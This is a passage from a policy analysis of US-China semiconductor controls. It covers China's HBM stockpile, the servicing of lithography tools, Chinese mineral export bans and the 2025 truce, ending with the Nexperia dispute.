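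Half of these chips contain no HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR around a slower kind of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could already produce in quantity. The chip moves data at half the speed of the 910C. It is reasonably good at processing a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but less suited to generating the answer, which requires constant reading from memory. Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei passed that number mostly by needing less HBM.

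There were signs of a shortage by autumn 2026. Huawei asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to reporting in The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). A Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei also raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

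These prices are weaker evidence of a depleted stockpile than they seem, because memory is scarce worldwide and most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older generation. The price of the 910C, which uses HBM2E, is a better guide. It rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, according to TrendForce. That is consistent with a shrinking stockpile, though strong demand for AI chips would also explain it.

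Once the reserve is gone, China's output of chips with HBM depends on smuggling and on what its own memory makers can produce. Estimates of domestic production in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a best guess of enough for about 600,000 AI chips but calls it highly uncertain. The lower estimate looks more accurate, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet had HBM in volume.

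### How growth shortens a stockpile

To see how long a reserve lasts, start with Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and its production in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascends that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs and packaging ruined a fifth, Huawei would have used about 7.3 million stacks, or roughly 600,000 a month. At a constant rate:

10.4 million ÷ 0.6 million = 17.3 months

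If monthly use doubles after each year of production, the reserve runs out after 14.7 months. The first year uses 7.2 million stacks and leaves 3.2 million, which last another 2.7 months at the new rate of 1.2 million a month. The table gives the same calculation for slower growth and for a reserve twice as large.

| Monthly use | 10.4 million stacks | 20.8 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 months | 35 months |
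| Up 50% each year | 16 months | 26 months |
| Doubles each year | 15 months | 23 months |

Growth in use makes little difference to the smaller reserve, because most of it is gone before use rises, but it greatly shortens how long the larger one lasts. If use stays constant, buying twice as much memory gives Huawei an extra 17 months, compared with less than nine if use doubles every year.

Growth on this scale is realistic. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that Ascend production rose by almost 60% in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to nearly double in 2026, although much of that increase comes from chips without HBM. A company can also ration its stock, or redesign its products as Huawei did, so dividing stock by use will often give too early a date for when the stock runs out. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates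 that some was left for 2026.

### Why machines need servicing

The same division does not work for chipmaking tools. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. Those tools could in principle make chips well into the 2030s, but how many they make depends on calibration, spare parts and software.

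Calibration matters most in lithography. Each new layer of a chip has to line up with the layers beneath it, and engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay". Overlay gets worse as the moving table that holds the wafer wears, or as heat and vibration shift the machine slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains that this is a particular problem for Chinese fabs because they rely on multi-patterning, which takes several passes to pattern a single layer, and every extra pass adds misalignment. A worn machine may therefore become useless for 7-nanometre processors while it still makes good chips for cars.

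Parts also wear out. The laser in a DUV machine has a limited life, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes an ASML engineer replacing it with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside Chinese fabs for this sort of work because an idle tool costs the fab money every hour.

A fab can store spare parts, and toolmakers' remarks in 2024 suggest that Chinese fabs have. But it has to guess which parts will fail, and spare parts don't cover everything it needs. TrendForce notes that outside repair firms may struggle to replace precision components, proprietary software and the settings used for each process. Chemicals are harder to store for long. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, generally deteriorates within months. There seem to be no reliable public estimates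 of China's stocks of parts and chemicals, so any forecast of how long its fabs could manage alone lacks important data.

Machines still in their crates may be the most exposed to a servicing ban. If the ban covered installation, a Chinese fab would have to set up a stored lithography machine without ASML's teams, and it might get more value from taking the machine apart for spares.

### Whether advanced fabs would fail within a year

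Some experts believe that the tools in China's advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them, according to ChinaTalk. McGuire gave no date but told Congress that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing. In 2024, when the Dutch government was reportedly planning to let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse, Bloomberg reported that some of the machines might be unable to run by 2025, according to Quartz.

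A fab that permanently lost 5% of its working machines each month would still have 54% of them after a year (0.95 to the twelfth power). To lose more than nine-tenths in a year, it would have to lose about a fifth of the remaining machines every month. Fabs can slow the decline by stripping dead machines for parts to repair others. But parts with a fixed life may wear out at around the same time in machines bought together, so a fab could lose several at once.

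ChinaTalk itself gives reasons to doubt the one-year claim. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field staff in China, although ASML sends specialists from abroad for some jobs. Many of these local hires would stay and work for the fabs directly, probably at higher pay. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacement lasers. There is also a busy trade in unauthorised parts, some made from leaked designs.

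Chinese fabs already do some of this work. Tom's Hardware summarises a Financial Times report that fabs including SMIC's have upgraded their immersion machines with wafer tables, optical parts and sensors from secondary markets, installed by independent engineers. Upgrading a machine is probably harder than replacing a worn part with an identical one, so this is good evidence of local skill. But ASML was still allowed to provide basic maintenance on these machines, so the upgrades don't show that the fabs could do without it.

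The closest thing to a real test began in October 2022, when American companies had to stop servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, kept operating and expanding. McGuire attributes this to its continued access to allied tools and maintenance. That must explain much of it, but allied companies such as Tokyo Electron presumably did not service American tools such as Lam Research's etching machines. SMIC must have either kept its American tools running without their makers' help or replaced them with Japanese and Chinese ones. Either outcome suggests that an advanced fab can survive the loss of official servicing for many of its tools.

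They provide little evidence about lithography, where the one-year claim is most plausible, because ASML never left. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may be slower and Chinese firms could not immediately replace a whole fleet. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's immersion machines. UBS analysts expect Chinese companies to manufacture their own in high volume in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The foreign machines would have to last at least that long.

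The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese fabs depend on the five largest toolmakers for measurement tools. McGuire says these companies have the entire market, but advanced Chinese fabs are still working even though KLA had to stop servicing their measurement tools in 2022.

Ending all allied servicing, as the MATCH Act seeks to do, would probably reduce China's advanced production gradually, at a pace set by lithography. The loss could still be severe within a year if the fabs cannot get lasers and optics. Nobody outside the fabs and their suppliers can estimate the loss well.

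### The argument that stockpiling defeats restrictions

If Chinese companies can buy what they need before each ban, the bans may seem pointless. For stockpiling to defeat a restriction outright, four things have to be true:

1. Buyers see the ban coming.
2. They can buy enough before it starts.
3. They can keep what they bought in working order.
4. They need nothing newer while the ban lasts.

Buyers have been able to foresee new restrictions fairly easily since 2022. BIS revised its chip rules every year until December 2024, and Patel and colleagues say that buyers could usually anticipate what each revision would cover. The HBM plan leaked about four months before the rule was published. But governments can act without warning, as with the EUV licence in 2019. Buyers can also guess wrong, as CXMT did when it stocked up on tools for a listing that did not happen and still had to pay for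 them.

Goods that production uses up are much harder to stockpile in sufficient quantity. Even a purchase of thirteen million stacks of HBM lasted only one to two years, and it was possible only because Samsung had memory that it could not sell to Western AI chip companies. With memory scarce in 2026, a Chinese buyer would find it difficult to repeat this. Machines are better suited to stockpiling because one purchase yields years of output, and Chinese buyers have had more time to get them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), which supports tighter controls, says the delay between American and allied rules gave them the opportunity.

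Upkeep is no obstacle to storing memory or dies. It is also no obstacle to keeping machines, as long as ASML and Tokyo Electron continue to service them. If the two companies stopped, this would probably still be true of much etching and deposition equipment, but it is unproven for lithography machines.

The assumption that buyers need nothing newer is weakest for AI. Huawei cannot use its leftover HBM2E memory in its 950DT chip, which needs faster memory in stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. The old stacks hold 16. Even with suitable memory, the 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Stored DUV machines are limited too. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC through 2030, largely because it lacks EUV. Older technology is good enough for many other purposes. Tom's Hardware mentions networking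 chips and specialised processors, for which a secure domestic supply may matter more than cost or efficiency.

A stockpile only has to last until domestic suppliers can take over, even if the ban continues for longer. China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have fallen short of that. Epoch AI uses estimates in which the HBM capacity of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028, while the foreign reserve was due to run out in 2026. The timing is better for China in lithography. Immersion machines have long service lives, and those bought in 2023 and 2024 could well still be running when Chinese replacements arrive, if fabs can maintain them.

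## China's counter-measures against the United States

Retaliation is a response meant to hurt whoever imposed or joined the restrictions, unlike stockpiling, which reduces the harm the restrictions do to China. Governments seldom state this intention openly, so outsiders usually have to infer it from a measure's timing, target and design.

Export limits adopted as industrial policy can look like retaliation. China set quotas on rare earth exports long before the chip dispute, and dropped them only after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2014. A new licence requirement for exporting a mineral may continue that policy and have little to do with US actions.

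A government may also restrict something so that it has a concession to offer later. This is hard to distinguish from retaliation, because a government can impose a measure in retaliation and later ease it as a concession. China has done this with several measures since 2025.

Laws that forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions are easy to distinguish from other counter-measures because they put pressure on the companies, which must break one country's law or the other's. The government that imposed the sanctions may lose nothing.

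### China's legal instruments

China's Export Control Law, in force since 2020, lets the Ministry of Commerce require licences for dual-use goods, much as BIS does in the United States. A gallium exporter must tell the ministry who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the metal. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or leave it unanswered for months. It can therefore tighten supply without announcing a ban, and it learns a good deal about foreign supply chains from the applications.

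The ministry can also single out buyers. On the first working day of 2025 it barred Chinese companies from selling dual-use goods to General Dynamics and 27 other American organisations. Caixin Global (2025) reported that this was the ministry's first such list since China issued new dual-use regulations in October 2024. The ministry can ban a company from all trade with China and investment there by placing it on the unreliable entity list. In October 2025 it added 14 organisations to that list, mainly American defence and intelligence firms and entities linked to Taiwan's defence sector, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. It also listed TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes Huawei's chips apart and publishes what it finds. A listing is mostly symbolic for a defence contractor with almost no sales in China.

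The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government refuse visas, freeze assets and ban dealings with people and organisations that help make or carry out foreign sanctions against China. It also forbids organisations to carry out such sanctions and lets Chinese companies sue those that do. In theory, a toolmaker that stops servicing a Chinese fab because American law requires it could face a claim in a Chinese court. Strict enforcement would drive away suppliers that China still needs, which is probably why the government has mostly used the law against defence firms and individuals.

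China can put pressure on American companies through ordinary regulatory reviews. In March 2023 China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic firms instead. In December 2024 the competition regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

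Chinese customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at ports in autumn 2025. The checks hurt an American company, but they also pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei's chips, so they were at least partly industrial policy.

### Measures and responses since 2022

The table sets the main Chinese steps beside the foreign measures that came just before them.

| Foreign measure | Chinese step | Link to a chip restriction |
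|---|---|---|
| US chip and tool rules, October 2022; Japan announces tool controls, 31 March 2023 | Review of Micron opens 31 March 2023; purchase ban 21 May | Inferred |
| The Netherlands publishes its lithography rule, June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, announced 3 July 2023 | Inferred |
| US revises its chip and tool rules, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, announced 20 October 2023 | Inferred |
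| US restricts memory and more tools and lists 140 organisations, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, 3 December; Nvidia antitrust case, 9 December | Inferred, but strong |
| US tariffs, February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | None: a reply to tariffs |
| US "reciprocal" tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths; dual-use ban on 16 US organisations | None: a reply to tariffs |
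| US Affiliates Rule, 30 September 2025 | Wider rare earth rules, 9 October 2025 | Inferred at first, partly stated afterwards |
| US rule on renting chips abroad, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | Stated |

None of the formal notices from 2023 and 2024 gives a chip restriction as the reason. For the ban of December 2024, the ministry cited only national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, according to the translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The evidence linking the 2023 mineral licences to chip restrictions is fairly weak, because the licences applied to exports to every country and the ministry could have been planning them anyway. The evidence is much stronger for the 2024 ban, which the ministry issued one day after the American rules. According to Caixin Global, it was the first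 time China had directed a mineral restriction specifically at the United States. The ban also took effect the day it was issued, whereas earlier restrictions had given exporters about a month.

The ministry very likely prepared the ban in advance, since the American plan had leaked in August and it had months to work on a response. It probably had only the publication date left to decide.

China introduced its rare earth licences in April 2025 in response to tariffs, but they soon became part of the chip dispute. The United States briefly required licences for chip-design software, then lifted the requirement after China agreed to resume magnet shipments. By then, each government had found that it could use a restriction in one field to obtain a concession in another, which makes it harder to tell what any later measure is responding to.

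China most clearly linked countermeasures to US chip restrictions in November 2026. After BIS announced its rule on data centres abroad, a ministry spokesperson said that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat came days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). One week later the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban, so it did not use its most obvious countermeasure.

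### The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce issued six export-control notices. Four added goods to the licensing list: five more rare earths, equipment for processing rare earths, synthetic diamond and other superhard materials, and lithium battery materials. The fifth covered rare earth technology. The sixth, Notice 61, extended the controls to goods that foreign companies make outside China.

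The ministry modelled Notice 61 closely on the two American rules that cover foreign-made products. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, a law firm's client note, traces the legal authority to Article 49 of the dual-use regulations. That article gave the ministry the power to regulate transfers of Chinese goods between foreign parties, a year before the ministry tried to use it.

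Rare earths are used in permanent magnets, which drive motors in cars, missiles and chipmaking tools. They are also used in sputtering targets, blocks of material from which some deposition machines knock atoms onto a wafer. Under Notice 61, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export such a magnet or target if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value. Suppose a German firm builds a magnet assembly for a wafer table and sells it to an American toolmaker for $50,000. If the Chinese dysprosium, terbium and similar materials inside are worth $50, the firm would have to apply to Beijing. If it made the magnets with Chinese rare earth processing technology, it would have to apply regardless of the value of the rare earths.

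Chinese officials cannot inspect goods shipped between other countries, such as from Germany to the United States, so the ministry planned to enforce the rule through declarations of compliance. Each Chinese exporter would give one to its customer, and a foreign company that re-exported the goods would have to give one to the next recipient. Companies caught breaking the rule would presumably have risked losing their supply from China.

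According to a summary table by the law firm Pillsbury, the ministry would in principle refuse applications to export to foreign military users, listed companies, and any subsidiary in which listed companies held at least half the shares. It would consider case by case any export for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the tools and materials for making either, or AI with potential military uses. These categories cover most of the advanced chip industry outside China. Their thresholds resemble those in the American rules, and the ownership test resembles the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had issued ten days earlier.

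The likeness is good evidence that the ministry had American chip policy in mind, though its stated reason was that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. On 12 October a spokesperson complained about the Affiliates Rule among other recent American measures, which comes close to admitting the link. But six notices full of item codes and technical definitions must have taken longer to write than the ten days between the Affiliates Rule and their publication, so the rule probably determined when China published them rather than what they contained.

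The foreign-made goods provisions were due to start on 1 December 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm. They never did.

### The truce and its extension

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the day after China issued the notices. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce. China suspended the October notices and the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and cut some tariffs. The White House also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

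Each side suspended its measures for a year, so they were due to return in November 2026. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, also to 10 January. China's suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire slightly later, and on 24 November China extended it too.

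| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium, germanium and graphite (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for tungsten and four other metals (February 2025) and seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
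| Chinese dual-use ban on 16 US organisations (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Chinese rules of October 2025, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

Although the ban is suspended, Chinese companies still need a licence to sell to the 16 organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Gallium and germanium exports also still need licences despite the suspension of their ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), calls the latest step an extension of the pause on measures specific to the United States and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". China can therefore use licensing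 to slow shipments at any time without formally breaking the truce.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, describes the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). That may be true, but a two-month extension also means China could soon restore the controls. The truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, so neither side can count on another extension.

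### The draft controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, with the truce still in force, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. They are part of a revision of its technology export catalogue that covers 40 technologies. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted.

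The draft would have little effect on American users of Chinese AI, because it would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would cover companies that deploy models overseas if those models contain restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

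China's commerce ministry said the proposed export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country. The revision has no stated link to a chip restriction, and the inferred link is weak. The draft seems closer to industrial policy than to retaliation, because it would mainly stop Chinese companies from giving away technology that the government wants to keep at home. China could still use it in bargaining if American companies came to depend on Chinese models.

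### What the mineral restrictions have cost

China has produced more than 90% of the world's primary gallium since 2014. Gallium compounds are used in radio chips, power electronics, lasers and LEDs, while germanium is used mainly in optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors are made from silicon, so withholding gallium and germanium does not stop Nvidia's production the way withholding lithography machines limits SMIC's.

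Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, a report from the US Geological Survey, estimated what a complete cut-off would cost. They published it shortly before the December 2024 ban, so their figures are a forecast for one year and not a measurement. Their model works in stages:

1. It removes China's exports from the world market and subtracts whatever stocks outside China could replace.
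2. It finds the price at which extra production elsewhere and lower use together close the remaining gap.
3. It reduces the amount available to American industry by the same proportion as in the rest of the world outside China.
4. It uses a table of trade between 405 American industries to find the pattern of output closest to normal that this smaller supply allows.
5. It subtracts the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the industries that buy it.

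The second stage depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. If the price rises from P to P′, the share of normal use that remains is

(P′ ÷ P)^e

where e is the price elasticity of demand, which Nassar and colleagues estimate at −0.53 for gallium. In their central case the price reaches about 2.58 times its old level, and 2.58 to the power −0.53 is 0.605. Users outside China would therefore have 60.5% of their normal supply, a loss of 39.5%.

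| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| China's net exports, 2022 | 159 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Price outside China | 2.58 times as high | Up 26% |
| Supply outside China | Down 39.5% | Down 5.5% |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Range | $1.7–8.2 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |

A cut-off of both metals would cost the United States $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7–9.0 billion. The loss from gallium would be about 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it would fall on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices would account for only 6% of the gallium loss. The rest would come from goods that companies could not make, because a device can be worth far more than the gallium in it.

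The central estimate for gallium relies on plants outside China producing much more than usual. By the model's equations, their extra output would equal about 46% of normal use outside China. Nassar and colleagues list idle capacity in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan but say it is unclear how quickly that capacity would be available. If those plants did not restart, the loss would be closer to the top of the range.

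However, the model also assumes that China cuts off exports to the whole world, which raises the estimate. The actual ban applied only to the United States, so Japanese and European buyers could still get Chinese gallium, leaving more of the non-Chinese supply for American buyers. On balance, $3.4 billion is probably too high for the ban China imposed, though it may be too low for a worldwide ban.

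Trade data suggest that the ban changed less than its wording implied. Chinese customs recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so the 2023 licensing rules had already stopped that trade. The ban seems to have rerouted the antimony trade through other countries. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, far more than usual, although neither country mines much antimony. The ministry had said that anyone who passed Chinese material to American buyers would be held legally responsible, but it evidently could not stop all such transfers.

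Prices are harder to interpret. Germanium reached record prices in China in 2024, before the ban. *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*, a report on the trade site Mining.com, attributes this to speculation that the state would buy the metal. An export restriction should, if anything, lower prices in the country that imposes it.

The export licences that China began requiring for rare earths in April 2025 had a much faster effect, and no other Chinese measure has produced so clear a fall and recovery in exports. China's exports of rare earth magnets to all countries fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly a quarter of the level a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of parts. Exports recovered to about 3,190 tonnes in June, after the two governments agreed to resume licensing, and shipments to the United States rose more than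 sevenfold that month.

### What Washington held back after October 2025

The Affiliates Rule is the best-documented measure that Washington gave up, because BIS had already put it into force. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China's support for its makers of older chips was unfair, but set the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027. The Financial Times reported that month that the administration had dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign and would not adopt major new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce.

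Retaliation was probably an important reason, but it is difficult to separate from the administration's own preferences. The administration had approved H20 sales before the October rules existed, so it already favoured selling more chips to China and needed less persuading.

Washington's restraint also had limits. BIS issued its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, a substantial new restriction, while the truce was in force. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury has led the trade talks with China, so the officials with the most reason to protect the truce apparently thought it would survive the rule.

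### Whether retaliation makes restrictions too costly

Some critics of export controls argue that China can retaliate in ways that harm the United States more than the controls benefit it. For that to be true, China must control something the United States cannot replace, be able to keep it from American buyers, and lose less by withholding it than those buyers do. China must also stop retaliating once the restrictions end, or the United States would gain nothing by lifting them.

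China's control over material supplies varies widely by material. It is weak for germanium, since Nassar and colleagues found that China could cut its exports by 58% before supply outside China fell, because stocks would fill the gap. It is stronger for gallium. Producers recover gallium as a by-product of refining bauxite, so they cannot quickly make more, and United Nations University cites a 2023 Reuters report that the American military had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. Even so, a loss of a few billion dollars would not by itself persuade a government that regards AI as a matter of national security to lift its chip restrictions. A cutoff of rare earth magnets is the most serious threat, since a shortage stopped a car factory within weeks. The economic estimates leave out military harm, which could matter more to Washington than lost output.

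The ban on selling these materials to American buyers is hard to enforce. Within months, antimony was reaching the United States through other countries. Magnets are easier to control than raw metal because they are made in specific shapes for particular customers, and a licence application identifies the customer. Notice 61 would have closed more of the routes through other countries, but the ministry has never had to enforce it.

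China's control would also weaken over time if the bans lasted. In 2024 the owner of a zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, was considering a $150 million project that it believed could recover enough gallium and germanium to meet as much as 80% of American consumption. The project would cost less than a twentieth of the loss predicted in the model for a single year. Companies had not built such plants earlier because Chinese metal was cheap. They still have reason to hesitate, since China can lift a ban and let prices fall again. Repeatedly suspending the bans for short periods may therefore protect China's position better than a permanent ban would.

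China's direct losses are clearly smaller than America's. Even at $500 a kilogram, a year's net exports of gallium would earn Chinese producers only about $80 million, against a modelled American loss of $3.1 billion. But the United States can respond with restrictions of its own, as it did with design software in 2025, and Trump's tariff threat that October put far more trade at risk. China accepted a truce within weeks, which suggests that its government did not expect to come out ahead if both sides kept escalating.

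China also seems unlikely to refrain from such measures if the American restrictions stopped. It took some of them in response to tariffs, and others would probably exist anyway. It kept its general licences through the truce and proposed the AI controls while the truce was in force. However, China suspended the December 2024 mineral ban while the American rules that had provoked it stayed in place, accepting much less than the removal of the chip and tool controls.

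So far, the threat of retaliation has been more effective against new American measures than against existing ones. It helped to stop the Affiliates Rule, but Washington has kept the main controls on chipmaking tools through every round of talks. A president deciding whether to add to those controls now has to consider the risk of a magnet shortage, which was not a serious concern in October 2022.

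## China's pressure on the allied supplier countries

China can also respond to American restrictions by pressing the countries that join them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have smaller economies than the United States and trade more with China relative to their size. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister Sjoerdsma leads China trade mission amid tensions*, puts trade between China and the Netherlands at around €90 billion in 2024. That is about 8% of Dutch GDP, whereas American goods trade with China comes to about 2% of American GDP. (The Dutch figure overstates the dependence, because many of the goods only pass through Rotterdam on their way to other countries.)

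An ally can also leave the coalition. The Dutch government could do so by approving licences for ASML's better immersion machines, which have no American equivalent.

Pressuring US allies has drawbacks for China too. It needs the goods these countries sell, so it cannot easily punish ASML or SK Hynix. A frightened ally may also move closer to the United States.

China presses allied supplier countries with threats, economic measures and offers of market access. China loses nothing if a threat works. Officials often make threats in private, so outsiders learn of them only from press reports. Economic measures do visible damage and make later threats more believable. Offers of market access give the ally something to lose. China sometimes combines these, for example by banning an export and then offering exemptions to companies whose governments cooperate.

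### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese electronics company Wingtech. It makes simple parts such as transistors, which typically cost under a dollar and go into products such as airbag controllers and window switches. It makes components in Europe and sends them to China for finishing. About 70% of its shipments used to come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

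The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the same restrictions to Nexperia, because Wingtech owned more than half of it. Nexperia's managers had worried about such restrictions for years. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that in late 2023 they asked the Dutch economics ministry to help the company gain recognition as Dutch. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, resisted the changes this required.

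On 30 September 2025, one day after it became clear that the American rule would cover Nexperia, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to take power over the company's main decisions. No Dutch government had invoked the act since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains the timing differently, accusing Zhang of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, which could have left Europe without Nexperia's products in an emergency. The American rule could also have influenced the timing, and the government acknowledges that it was trying to get Nexperia exempted from it.

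Some of Nexperia's board members went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears company disputes. In October the court suspended Zhang and temporarily transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator. The government says it had no part in that decision.

China responded within days by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. Most of the damage was outside the Netherlands. TTNews reported that Honda halved production at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one on 28 October. According to a memo to dealers described in CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025), the shortage would affect about 110,000 vehicles in North America. Honda put the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. A Honda executive told reporters that the company had relied on a single supplier for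 some of the parts, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. At three Bosch plants in Germany and Portugal, about 3,500 of 7,100 employees went on leave or worked different hours, judging by figures from DIGITIMES.

Nexperia's Dutch headquarters also contributed to the shortage, alongside China's export ban, when it stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants on 26 October. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Nexperia-Related Issues*, holds the Dutch side fully responsible for the disruption. That cannot be right for the first stoppages, since Honda began cutting production only a day after the wafers stopped, but the wafer halt probably explains much of the later shortage. After China eased its ban, the European carmakers' association said chips would remain scarce as long as wafers could not reach China,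 according to Tom's Hardware's *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*.

China announced exemptions on 1 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Exports had resumed by 7 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling China's steps "a show of goodwill". China's Ministry of Commerce, in its *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference* (2025), welcomed the suspension as a first step but said it did not address the root cause.

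The order of events suggests that China eased its ban as part of a deal with Washington, before the Dutch had conceded anything. Even so, the ban probably led the Dutch government to suspend its order. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Spat Eases as Chip Flows Open Door to Dutch Retreat* (2025) reported on 7 November that the government was ready to do so now that exports had resumed. Suspending the order conceded less than it appeared to, because the court had removed Zhang and the court's measures stayed in place.

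Wingtech has still not recovered control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a split between the company's Chinese divisions and its European and Southeast Asian ones. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

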